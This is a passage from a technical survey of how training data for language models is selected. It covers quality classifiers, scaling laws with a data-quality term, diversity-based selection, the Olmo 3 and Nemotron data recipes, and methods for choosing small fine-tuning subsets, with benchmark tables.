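Nobody checks at any point whether a document is true.

### What the score measures

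If the classifier is as good as it can be, a document x gets the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where p<sub>ref</sub> is how common such documents are in the reference set and p<sub>web</sub> how common they are in the crawl. Only the ratio of the two matters. Suppose physics explanations make up 4% of the reference set and 1% of the crawl, while news reports make up 20% of both. The physics pages score 0.8 and the news reports 0.5, although news is five times as common in the reference set. The filter rewards a document for being unlike the rest of the web as much as for being like the reference set.

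Of the three criteria, this quality score comes closest to measuring informativeness, in Newman-Griffis's sense of fit to the goal, provided that the reference set resembles the goal. It measures reliability only indirectly, to the extent that carefully written text is also accurate. A well-written explanation with the wrong drug dose would probably score about as well as one with the right dose.

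Classifiers can also learn unintended features. When the team used OpenOrca, a collection of three million questions with model-written answers, as the reference set, the classifier learned to prefer short documents because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages. The preference disappeared only when the team matched the lengths of the web pages in the training sample to OpenOrca's. No reference set was best on every benchmark, so "quality" depends partly on the test a developer has in mind.

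### Higher benchmark scores without lower loss

The obvious explanation is that these filters work by finding more text like the reference set. To test this, the team trained models with 350 million parameters on 8 billion tokens each from RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens. They varied the reference set and the share of documents kept, but always kept enough that no model had to repeat data. This separates the effect of quality from that of repetition, which complicates many of the comparisons that favour unfiltered text.

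Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filters became stricter. However, the filter based on mathematical web pages lowered accuracy at its strictest setting, perhaps because the remaining text was too specialised.

The loss on the reference sets behaved differently. It fell as the filter tightened and then rose again, except when ARC-Easy was the reference. With two of the reference sets, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered data. A filter that worked by imitating the reference set should not have this effect.

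The ratio in the formula explains this. The team split KnowledgePile into ten groups by filter score and measured the loss on each. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the top group and rose sharply on the bottom group. The filter therefore favoured text like the least web-like part of the reference set, not text like the set as a whole. That part also happened to resemble the benchmarks most closely.

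The team also compared the filter with importance sampling, which picks web documents so that the selection as a whole matches the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference, importance sampling gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the filter did, but also lower benchmark accuracy. With ARC-Easy as the reference, it improved both loss and accuracy, so matching the reference set works well when that set is itself the test.

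The team also report that filtered data can beat the reference set used to build the filter. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web dataset, then used that selection as the reference set for a second filter, which kept the top 1%. A model trained on the second selection reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for one trained on the first. Because the reference set in this test was itself web text, the result shows that a second, stricter round of filtering helped, but not that filtered web text beats carefully edited text.

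Their last test asks whether the score ranks documents by quality at all. On their definition, a clean dataset is better than a dirty one if a model trained on the clean data predicts the *dirty* text at least as well as a model trained on the dirty text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{clean}},D_{\text{dirty}})\le\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{dirty}},D_{\text{dirty}})$$

This can happen because training is imperfect and clean text may be easier to learn from. When the team dirtied text by shuffling the words in some documents, cleaner training data mostly did produce this result. (Mohri and colleagues found that shuffled pages can help, but they added those pages to a fixed pool, whereas here the shuffled pages replaced clean ones.) Training data with higher filter scores did not consistently have the same effect. Models trained on documents with middling scores predicted both the bottom 30% and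 the top 5% better than models trained on those groups did, possibly because the middling documents are more diverse.

The team conclude that a quality filter is mainly useful for removing bad data at scale, and that developers should not use it to select a tiny "golden" subset. The loss results support this conclusion. The benchmark results support it less clearly, since accuracy usually kept rising as the filter tightened. All of these results come from small models with short training runs.

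It also remains unclear how strict a filter should be. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that the best share of Nemotron-CC to keep rose with compute, but it compared only four shares, and the rise was much slower when model size stayed fixed. The Apple and Oxford team looked for the same trend with their own filters and found no clear one after allowing for noise.

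### Putting quality into a scaling law

The usual formula for predicting a language model's loss, known as the Chinchilla law, takes account of the size of the model and the number of training tokens but ignores what the tokens contain. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality parameter Q, which runs from just above 0 to 1 for clean data:

$$L=E+A\,N^{-\alpha}+B\,D^{-\beta}\,Q^{-\gamma}$$

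Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The other letters are constants estimated from experiments.

To estimate the constants, the researchers trained a small Llama-style model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of C4 at seven levels of quality. They ran each combination three times, for 63 runs in all. They lowered the quality by replacing half the tokens in a share of the documents with random ones. At Q = 0.75, for example, a quarter of the documents are damaged. The best fit gave B ≈ 1,441.5, β ≈ 0.396 and γ ≈ 0.401. Because every model was the same size, the first two terms merge into a single constant, 3.439.

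With a billion clean tokens, the predicted loss is

$$3.439+\frac{1441.5}{(10^9)^{0.396}}\approx 3.439+0.395\approx 3.83$$

If half the documents are damaged, the last term grows by a factor of 2<sup>0.401</sup>, or 1.32, and the loss becomes 3.96, the same as from training on 500 million clean tokens. The damaged half of the dataset therefore did almost nothing to reduce the loss, but it did no harm beyond using compute.

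Deleting the damaged documents without replacing them leaves the loss at 3.96 but halves the compute. Replacing them with new clean documents lowers the loss to 3.83. A developer with unused clean text should therefore filter, while one who has already used all the clean text gains only a shorter training run.

By Subramanyam and colleagues' own definition, the effective amount of data depends on γ divided by β. This ratio is about 1.01 for language modelling, so the effective amount of data falls almost exactly in step with quality. They draw a more optimistic conclusion from γ being well below 1, which is that models tolerate moderate corruption and the effective amount of data falls more slowly than quality. That conclusion does hold for their second task, English-to-German translation, where the ratio is about 0.69 and halving Q is equivalent to losing 38% of the data. In that experiment,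 however, they blanked out tokens instead of swapping in random ones, which may be a milder kind of damage.

Random tokens are also much easier to recognise than the faults of real web pages. Nobody has measured Q for a real crawl in this way. Subramanyam and colleagues suggest that Q could combine noise, narrow coverage, repetition and synthetic text in one number, but they varied only noise. A single number would hide the conflict between reliability and representativeness, since a clean but narrow dataset could have the same Q as a broad but noisy one.

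### How scoring documents one by one narrows coverage

A quality filter scores each document on its own. If a crawl contains ten thousand good introductions to photosynthesis, all of them pass, even though a model learns almost nothing new from the last thousand. A slightly clumsy page scores no higher for being the only one on its subject. Scoring documents this way can also remove text in minority dialects if the reference set contains little of it.

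In *Learning from the Best, Differently*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored documents from Nemotron-CC on several aspects of quality and built pools ranging from the best 100 billion tokens to the best 900 billion. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each pool, and the model trained on the highest-scoring pool did worst. The documents in that pool were also the most alike, judging by the distances between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning).

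Quality filtering can also reduce coverage of a particular subject. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens of web text. The DCLM classifier's top 40% gave 50.2% accuracy on seven language benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for a selection chosen for diversity and 47.7% for a random sample. On computer code, the diverse selection did best, with a loss of 2.56 bits per byte, compared with 2.67 for the filtered text and 2.73 for the random sample. Adding a separate code dataset narrowed the gap between the diverse and filtered selections to 0.01 bits per byte. The filtered text did better than the random sample on both the benchmarks and code, so filtering reduced coverage only modestly.

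### Choosing whole sets

Diversity belongs to a set of documents, so a method that aims for it has to judge each document by what it adds to the others. Ma and colleagues do this with leverage scores. They represent each document as an embedding z of length one, and compare it with the n documents already chosen, whose embeddings form the rows of a matrix X:

$$\ell(z;X)=z^{\top}\left(\tfrac{1}{n}X^{\top}X+\lambda I\right)^{-1}z$$

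The small constant λ prevents division by zero. The score is high when z points in a direction that is rare among the documents already chosen. Suppose 90% of the selection so far lies in a direction that represents news and 10% in one that represents recipes. A pure news page then scores about 1/0.9, or 1.1, and a pure recipe page about 1/0.1, or 10, so the algorithm adds the recipe page first. The algorithm starts with a few random documents, adds the highest scorers, recalculates the scores, and repeats until it has selected the required share. On one crawl this took three hours, compared with nine days for an earlier method with a similar aim.

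Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, measure diversity by what a model would learn from the documents. They run each one through a small language model and calculate its gradient, the parameter change that the document calls for. A measure called G-Vendi then estimates how many distinct gradients a set contains:

$$\text{G-Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The λ<sub>i</sub> are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between gradients, scaled to add to 1. G-Vendi is 1 for four documents with identical gradients and 4 for four documents with completely unrelated gradients. Lee and colleagues give every document a weight, adjust the weights to maximise a combination of G-Vendi and average quality score, and keep the half of the documents with the largest weights. The quality scores come from the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

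He and colleagues also take the top documents but rank them differently. An OpenAI model grades sample documents on eleven qualities, including coherence, depth, difficulty and factual accuracy. These grades overlap, so adding them up would reward the same kind of document several times. To avoid this, they use principal component analysis to turn the grades into uncorrelated scores, and take the best documents on each of the first four. The four selections have only about 2% of their text in common. Of the three methods, only this one considers factual accuracy, although the grader judges it from the text alone.

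The table gives average benchmark accuracy in per cent. The averages cover different benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Method and source of text | Random sample | Quality alone | Diversity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spokes, DCLM | 52.5 | 53.0 | 52.9 | **54.0** |
| Spokes, FineWeb | 45.1 | 44.6 | 45.6 | **46.5** |
| Leverage scores, Common Crawl | 47.7 | **50.2** | 48.9 | not tested |
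| He and colleagues, Nemotron-CC | 63.2 | 63.4 | not tested | **66.3** |

Selecting data for both quality and diversity beats random sampling by 1.4 to 3.1 points. Selecting for diversity alone gains 0.4 to 1.2 points, and on Common Crawl, the least processed of these sources, it does worse than an ordinary quality filter. A likely reason is that spam is diverse too, so selecting for diversity doesn't reliably remove it. DCLM and Nemotron-CC have already been filtered for quality, so another quality filter has less to remove.

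Some of these differences are too small to rely on. In the FineWeb row, the quality filter falls below random only because of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which its score dropped from 64.1 to 49.5. Without BoolQ, the filter would be 1.1 points ahead. The developers of the Olmo 3 models dropped BoolQ from their own tests because models tended to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no. He and colleagues report what appears to be the same configuration twice, with averages of 66.3 and 65.6, so a gap of half a point could easily be chance. Their gain of about three points over random looks more reliable.

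### How open models combine the criteria

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, describes the full process of preparing pretraining data. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Filters for spam, repetition and non-English text removed 84.6% of them, leaving 38.7 billion. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages reduced that to 9.7 billion.

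Next, the team sorted the documents into 24 topics and scored them with a quality classifier. The classifier's reference set was DCLM's plus two collections of chatbot conversations. The team then divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, which made 480 groups. This ranks pages about cooking only against each other, so a classifier that gives science pages higher scores cannot remove cooking altogether.

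The team set the share of each topic by training many models with 30 million parameters on different random mixtures, fitting equations that predict performance from the mixture, and picking the mixture with the best predicted performance. That mixture contained much more science and software than the web does. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, it improved performance on 41 of 54 tasks and made it slightly worse on the other 13. The resulting data are representative of the tasks in the team's test suite rather than of the web or the people who write it.

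Within each topic, the team discarded the lowest-quality tiers and repeated the highest. In the report's example, they drop the bottom 40% of documents and include the top 5% seven times, the most repetition they found worthwhile. They had removed duplicates first so that any repetition would be deliberate. In tests on smaller datasets, repeating the best documents worked better than simply keeping one copy of everything above a threshold.

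But repetition narrows coverage further. If we needed 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, a plain threshold would take the top quarter. Three copies of the top 5% would fill 150 billion tokens and leave room for only the next 10%, so the model would see 15% of the pool instead of 25%. Olmo 3's final pretraining mix had 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from Common Crawl, and used about a third of the web documents that survived deduplication.

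*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model with 550 billion parameters, describes pretraining that favoured diversity for the first 15 trillion tokens and quality for the last 5 trillion. In the second phase, NVIDIA gave more weight to filtered PDF documents and reduced the share of web text and synthetic text based on it from about 49% to 38%. The web text included a "medium" quality tier as well as the higher ones, so NVIDIA did not train only on the best text, even though it had access to a great deal of good text.

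*Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes this order as general practice, and explains that a model mostly picks up broad knowledge at first, when data quality matters less than it does later. *Gaperon* (2025), on a set of English and French models, describes replacing some web text with better sources as training went on. The practice fits Newman-Griffis's account of a balance that changes from stage to stage, but the change begins well before fine-tuning. It is evidence only of what developers believe, because none of these recipes includes a run of the same size with the order reversed.

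The Olmo team went further in mid-training, reducing Common Crawl's share to 22.5% of 100 billion tokens and drawing all of it from the top 10% by quality score. Mathematics and code made up about 39%, and most of the rest was questions and answers, worked reasoning, instructions and scientific documents. To decide whether to include a dataset, the team usually continued training a model on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with that of continued training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. This comparison directly measures how informative a dataset is for a particular model at a particular point in its training.

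The team also tried two lopsided mixtures, which show what specialisation costs:

| Mid-training mixture | Mathematics | Code | Non-science multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, questions and instructions | 27.5 | 11.9 | **78.1** | 72.5 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning | **60.8** | **35.6** | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | **73.1** |

Dropping the questions and instructions raised the mathematics score by 3.5 points but lowered the score on general multiple-choice questions by 7.8. The final mixture lost a little performance in each specialist area and kept nearly all of it elsewhere. No single ranking of documents by quality could have produced this mixture, because the value of another page of mathematics depended on how much mathematics the mixture already contained.

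Nearly all the evidence for filtering comes from benchmarks, and benchmark questions can leak into the training data. The Olmo team found complete test or validation sets in some of the public datasets they had planned to use. When they removed the leaked questions and repeated mid-training, scores fell substantially on some benchmarks, including the reading comprehension tests DROP and SQuAD. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked in full, the score went up, apparently because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test.

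## The case for small, targeted fine-tuning sets

Pretraining on trillions of tokens gives a model most of the breadth it will ever have. Many researchers conclude that a fine-tuning set only has to show the model which of its abilities to use, without repeating that breadth. A few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen examples may be enough for that. This is the reasoning behind Newman-Griffis's second claim, that fine-tuning data can give up some representativeness to be more informative. Supporters often go further and expect the small set to produce a better model than the large one, as well as costing less. They disagree about whether the model also needs some general data during fine-tuning to keep its breadth.

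### Active learning and the combined score

Researchers were already trading informativeness against representativeness before foundation models existed. Active learning is used when someone has a large pool of unlabelled examples but can afford to have only a few labelled. An algorithm trains a classifier on the labelled examples, picks the next example for a person to label, and repeats. *Exploring Representativeness and Informativeness for Active Learning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2019; accepted for publication in 2015) defines informativeness as an example's ability to reduce the classifier's error on new data, and representativeness as how well the example reflects the structure of the unlabelled pool.

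Neither criterion works well alone. An algorithm that looks only for informative examples relies on a classifier trained on very few labels, so it can keep sampling from the wrong region. One that looks only for representative examples may need many labels before it finds the boundary between the classes. The simplest remedy, as the review *Multi-Domain Active Learning* (2021) describes it, is a weighted sum:

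$$a_{\text{overall}}=a_{\text{informativeness}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{representativeness}}$$

Du and colleagues use a more detailed version. For a single candidate i, their algorithm minimises

$$M_1(i,i)+M_2(i)-M_3(i)+\beta\,C(i)$$

M<sub>1</sub> holds the similarities among candidates. The entry used here is a candidate's similarity to itself, which is the same for every candidate. M<sub>2</sub> is the candidate's similarity to the labelled examples, and M<sub>3</sub> is its similarity to the unlabelled pool. C must be small when the classifier is unsure, so it could be the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels. The constant β sets the weight of informativeness.

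Suppose candidate A has similarities of 0.5 to the labelled set and 0.6 to the pool, and a gap of 0.1. Candidate B has similarities of 0.1 and 0.5, and a gap of 0.4. Without M<sub>1</sub>, A scores −0.1 + 0.1β and B scores −0.4 + 0.4β. The algorithm picks B, the more novel example, when β is below 1, and A, the more uncertain one, when β is above 1.

Du and colleagues report that the method consistently beat earlier algorithms on fifteen standard datasets. They credit two earlier groups with combining the criteria under stronger assumptions about the data. *Rebuilding Trust in Active Learning with Actionable Metrics* (2020) describes other methods that first shortlist examples by uncertainty and then choose a representative batch from the shortlist.

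In all these methods, "representative" means similar to the pool. If a pool of skin photographs contains few pictures of dark skin, an algorithm that matches the pool perfectly will also choose few of them. The scores also don't measure reliability, because the algorithm accepts whatever label the annotator supplies.

When developers fine-tune a language model, every instruction in the pool usually already has a response. They therefore select examples to save compute and to leave out poor or repetitive ones, rather than to reduce labelling.

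### Results with about a thousand examples

Meta's LIMA experiment popularized the case for small fine-tuning sets in 2023. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, and human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data Based on Orthogonal Rules* that the 1,000 examples also did better than a set of about 50,000. The LIMA team proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

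Two projects applied the idea to mathematical reasoning in early 2025. The s1 project selected 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 by screening for quality, difficulty and diversity. After fine-tuning on these, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 50.0% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It solved 36.7% after training on 1,000 random questions and 53.3% after training on all 59,000. The test has only 30 problems, so the full set was one problem ahead of the selected set and the random set was four behind. LIMO reached 57.1% on the same test with 817 examples.

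Both projects used a model already trained on a great deal of mathematics. Their results are therefore good evidence that a small set can bring out an ability the model already has, but not that it can teach a new one.

Later work mostly confirms that training on a subset can beat training on the whole pool, though the subsets are usually larger than in earlier work. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a selected tenth of a dataset outperformed models trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) chose 10,000 examples from each of three pools and found the largest gains on the noisier ones. On one of these noisier pools, the subset beat the full data by 4.89 points with a Llama 3 model and by 3.29 with a Qwen2.5 model. Small sets may therefore do better partly because they omit bad examples, although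 any wrong labels that remain have fewer correct ones to outweigh them.

### Difficulty and uncertainty

The oldest informativeness scores rate examples by how hard they are for the model, on the assumption that it learns most from hard ones. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) adapted five such scores to language models. One is the example's perplexity. Another, confidence, is the average probability the model assigns to the correct answer over several epochs, and variability is how much that probability fluctuates. A fourth measures how much the gradients vary during training.

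The fifth, pointwise V-usable information, measures how much the question helps the model find the answer. It requires two fine-tuned copies of the model, one trained with the questions and one without. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.25 without the question and 0.5 with it, the question supplies one bit of usable information. Examples with low values count as difficult.

These scores don't all measure the same property. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared two difficulty-based methods that each chose 30% of the same dataset. Their selections overlapped by close to the 30% expected by chance. On artificial data, one of the methods mostly chose examples that most people would call easy, because the classifier already got them right and they lay far from the decision boundary.

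### Influence on a target set

A second approach asks which training examples would improve performance on a small set of target examples. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, explain the best-known version, TracIn, which scores a training example z against a target example z′:

$$I(z,z')=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\,\big\langle\nabla L(z;\theta_t),\,\nabla L(z';\theta_t)\big\rangle$$

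Here θ<sub>t</sub> denotes the model's parameters at checkpoint t, η<sub>t</sub> the learning rate and L the loss. The formula sums the dot product from Xu and colleagues' definition of data quality over several checkpoints.

Calculating gradients for every example takes a lot of compute when a model has billions of parameters. Chen and colleagues compress the target model into a smaller one that produces similar influence scores. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a compressed 1.5-billion-parameter version selected better data than an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. LESS, a widely used method, reduces the computation by compressing the gradients and comparing only their directions.

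In *PRISM*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared LESS with random selection on four models. Each method chose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples. The table shows how many points LESS beat random selection by, averaged over three runs.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Multilingual questions (TyDi, F1) | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +1.3 | +3.6 | **+5.8** | +0.9 |
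| Llama-2-13B | +1.5 | +1.0 | **+4.7** | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.3 | **+1.3** |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.6 | −1.3 | **+2.0** | +1.3 |

LESS helped the two older models on every benchmark and the two newer ones less consistently. One plausible reason is that newer models have already had more training on tasks like these, so they gain less from the same pool.

Lin and colleagues also propose giving more weight to target examples for which the model already tends to prefer the correct response, reasoning that training can strengthen those behaviours most easily. With this weighting, Llama-2-7B's multilingual score was 54.2, compared with 52.8 with LESS, but its general-knowledge score was slightly lower than with random selection.

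### The change after light tuning

*InstructDiff* takes a third approach, which is to tune the model a little and see what changes. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *InstructDiff*, fine-tune a base model on a random tenth of the data. They then run both versions over every example and calculate two differences:

$$\Delta\text{NLL}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{tuned}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}},\qquad \Delta H=H_{\text{base}}-H_{\text{tuned}}$$

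𝓛 is the average loss per token of the response, and H is the average entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. ΔH is the decrease in H after tuning, so it is 0.3 if entropy on a response falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and −0.2 if entropy rises from 0.8 to 1.0.

Su and colleagues first discard the tenth of examples with the lowest ΔNLL, which they regard as redundant, and the tenth with the highest, which they think the model cannot interpret. From the rest, they select those with the lowest ΔH. For medical questions and general instructions, tuning lowered the entropy of almost every example, so the selected examples are those where it fell least. For mathematics, entropy rose for about half the examples, and the selected ones are those where it rose most. Su and colleagues suggest that reasoning benefits from keeping several solution paths open.

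Each experiment started with 10,000 examples. The selected set contained 1,000 examples, or 2,000 for code. The scores are benchmark averages and are comparable only within a row.

| Domain and base model | All examples | Lowest ΔH | Highest ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1 | **31.6** | 22.1 |
| Medical questions, Llama 3 8B | 53.1 | **56.4** | 48.2 |
| General instructions, Llama 3 8B | 4.9 | **7.5** | 4.9 |
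| Code, Llama 3 8B | 43.0 | **45.1** | 39.8 |

Removing the initial filter lowered the medical score to 50.9, below that of the full dataset. In mathematics, reducing the random sample from 10% of the data to 1% cut the score to 25.0.

A simpler rule captures much of the benefit in mathematics. Choosing the examples on which the base model had the lowest entropy gave a score of 29.8, without preliminary tuning. Choosing the examples with the lowest perplexity gave 27.0, while choosing those with the highest gave only 22.8. This contradicts the assumption that harder examples are more informative, at least for a model of this size learning from worked solutions.

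### D3 and its three scores

*D3* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to Newman-Griffis's triad. It scores examples for diversity, difficulty and dependability, which roughly correspond to representativeness, informativeness and reliability.

The diversity score is the distance from an example z to the nearest example in the set Q chosen so far:

$$d_1(z,Q)=\min_{z'\in Q}d(z,z')$$

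The distance is between embeddings from the model that the developer wants to tune. A near-copy of a chosen example scores close to zero, while an example from a part of the pool where nothing has been chosen scores high, even if examples like it are rare. The score therefore favours covering the whole pool over matching its proportions.

For difficulty, Zhang and colleagues start from the loss but correct a flaw in it. When an instruction asks for a random password, the loss on any particular password is high because thousands of others would have been equally good. Training on it teaches the model almost nothing. A high loss is more useful when the model was confident and wrong. The score for each token is therefore

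$$d_{2,t}=\sigma(L_t)\cdot\max\!\left(1-\frac{H_t}{(\log V)^{\beta}},\,0\right)$$

where L<sub>t</sub> is the loss, σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, H<sub>t</sub> is the entropy of the model's prediction and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The example's score is the average over its tokens. Take a vocabulary of 32,000, with β and the scaling constant inside σ both set to 1. A token with a loss of 3 then scores 0.82 if the entropy is 1, but only 0.21 if the entropy is 8. Active learning would usually favour the uncertain case. Zhang and colleagues reverse the preference because they think a pretrained model needs to correct its confident mistakes more than it needs new knowledge.

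The dependability score comes from a second language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It receives the instruction and the response, and is prompted to answer 1 if the response is fluent, accurate and clear, and 0 otherwise. The score d<sub>3</sub> is the probability of "1" divided by the combined probability of "1" and "0".

All three scores then enter one objective, for a chosen share of the pool:

$$Q=\arg\min_{Q}\ \max_{z\in D}\ d_1(z,Q)\,d_2(z)\,d_3(z)$$

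Every difficult and dependable example in the pool D should end up close to at least one chosen example. Finding the exact solution is impractical, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the example whose three scores have the highest product. Multiplying the scores differs from the weighted sum used in active learning, where a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. An example with scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 has a product of 0.045, so it ranks below one with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, whose product is 0.27.

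Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama2-7B on 5% of each of three instruction datasets: Alpaca, the least reliable, and the cleaner AlpacaGPT4 and WizardLM. A judge model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compared each fine-tuned model's answers to 1,030 instructions with those of a model trained on the full dataset. A winning score of 1 means a tie, and 1.27 means wins exceeded losses by 27% of the instructions. IFD, a competing method, scores difficulty by how much the instruction helps the model predict the response.

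| Selection method | Alpaca | AlpacaGPT4 | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| IFD | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| D3 | **1.27** | **1.19** | **1.11** |
| D3 without diversity | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| D3 without difficulty | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| D3 without dependability | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.06 |

Removing diversity hurt performance the most and left the method worse than random selection on all three datasets. Removing dependability hurt the least, with the largest drop on Alpaca, as one would expect, because most examples in the cleaner datasets had dependability scores close to 1. The dependability test catches only faults that the second model can recognise, so a fluent answer with a subtle factual error might pass.

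The judge also belongs to the same model family as the dependability scorer, so the two may favor similar responses. D3 also ranked first for each dataset on AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark that Zhang and colleagues ran with GPT-4o. On the Alpaca dataset, it scored 42.0, compared with 28.0 for the full data and 28.3 for a random 5%.

More data was not always better. On Alpaca, D3's winning score rose to 1.31 with 10% of the examples but fell to 1.23 with 15%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on 64,881 examples from Taobao Live, a shopping service where the model writes sales scripts for presenters. With 10% of the data, D3's overall winning score against the full set was 1.11, compared with 0.93 for random selection. IFD, the runner-up on the public datasets, came last with 0.71. A difficulty score that works on general instructions may therefore fail in a specialised domain.

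### Redundancy among high-scoring examples

Influence scores, like quality filters, rate each example on its own, so many of the top-scoring examples may teach the model the same thing. D3's diversity term avoids this problem.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, trained small image classifiers on images chosen from pools of 5,000 handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. When the selection was small, ordinary influence scores picked digits from only a few classes. On both datasets, classifiers trained on images chosen by these scores did worse than those trained on randomly chosen images.

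To fix this, they approximate the effect of an example on the target loss more accurately. When the algorithm has already chosen a set S from the pool, the estimated change from adding example i is

$$m(i\mid S)\approx\frac{1}{N}\Big[-g\cdot u_i+\frac{1}{N}\,u_i\cdot(H_f u_S)+\frac{1}{2N}\,u_i\cdot(H_f u_i)\Big]$$

Here f is the target loss, g its gradient, H<sub>f</sub> its curvature, N the number of examples in the original training set, u<sub>i</sub> the parameter shift associated with example i, and u<sub>S</sub> the sum of those shifts over the chosen set. The algorithm picks the example with the lowest value. The first term is the ordinary influence score. The second penalizes repetition, since it grows when the example would move the parameters in the same way as those already chosen. The third depends on the candidate alone. The formula balances usefulness against redundancy without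 a hand-set constant like λ or β.

Heo and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 13,534 examples, 5% of the pool, chosen separately for each of seven tasks. The results below are averages over five runs.

| Selection method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Algebra questions (AQuA) | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 63.0 |
| Ordinary influence | 19.4 | 20.6 | 57.3 |
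| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 61.2 |
| Influence with the repetition penalty | **52.7** | **30.9** | **66.9** |

Ordinary influence did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks. LESS beat random selection on four, and its low average is largely due to AQuA. Without that task, it would have averaged 69.9, compared with 69.4 for random selection. LESS scored 8.8% on AQuA, well below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, probably because the model stopped answering in the expected format. On GSM8K, two methods that selected text similar to the task scored about 58%, higher than any influence-based method.

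Imbalanced labels make the problem worse. In a hate-speech dataset where only 10% of posts were hateful, Du, Song and colleagues found that LESS selected very few hateful posts until the selection included 90% of the data. Examples with the same label tend to have similar gradients, so the more common label dominated the selection. LESS performed well only when the selection had to keep the original label proportions. The same constraint could harm methods that select hard examples, because those methods are designed to favour rare cases such as hateful posts.

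### Random selection as a baseline

A random sample takes no effort to choose and roughly preserves the make-up of the pool. Pandia and colleagues compared random selection with their five difficulty scores on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday reasoning. They used Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B and kept between 1% and 75% of the data. Some scores did well on particular datasets, but random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. Accuracy had levelled off by the time they kept half the data.

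To find out why, they grouped the training examples into clusters and compared each subset's distribution over the clusters, Q, with that of the full data, P:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero when the subset has the same make-up as the full data. If the full data are split equally among four clusters and a subset takes 70% of its examples from one cluster and 10% from each of the others, the result is about 0.11.

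Random subsets always had the lowest average divergence. Across the datasets and models, the correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90. Some of this correlation may reflect subset size, since larger subsets resemble the full data more closely and also produce better models.

Pandia and colleagues also tried dividing the data into as many clusters as the number of examples they wanted, then taking one example from each. On the three question sets, this did about as well as random selection. On Tülu 3, a much more varied mixture of instruction data, it beat every other method when the subset was small. Random selection is less dependable there because a random 1% of the 939,000 examples would include only about nine from a source that makes up 0.1% of the mixture.

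Other experiments suggest that random selection is easiest to beat on large, mixed or noisy pools. *H-MSAE* (2026) chose 50,000 examples from Tülu 3 for quality and coverage, and these outperformed both a random 50,000 and the full mixture at each of three scales. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports a method that beat random selection clearly in some settings but only slightly when the training pool and the target data came from the same source.

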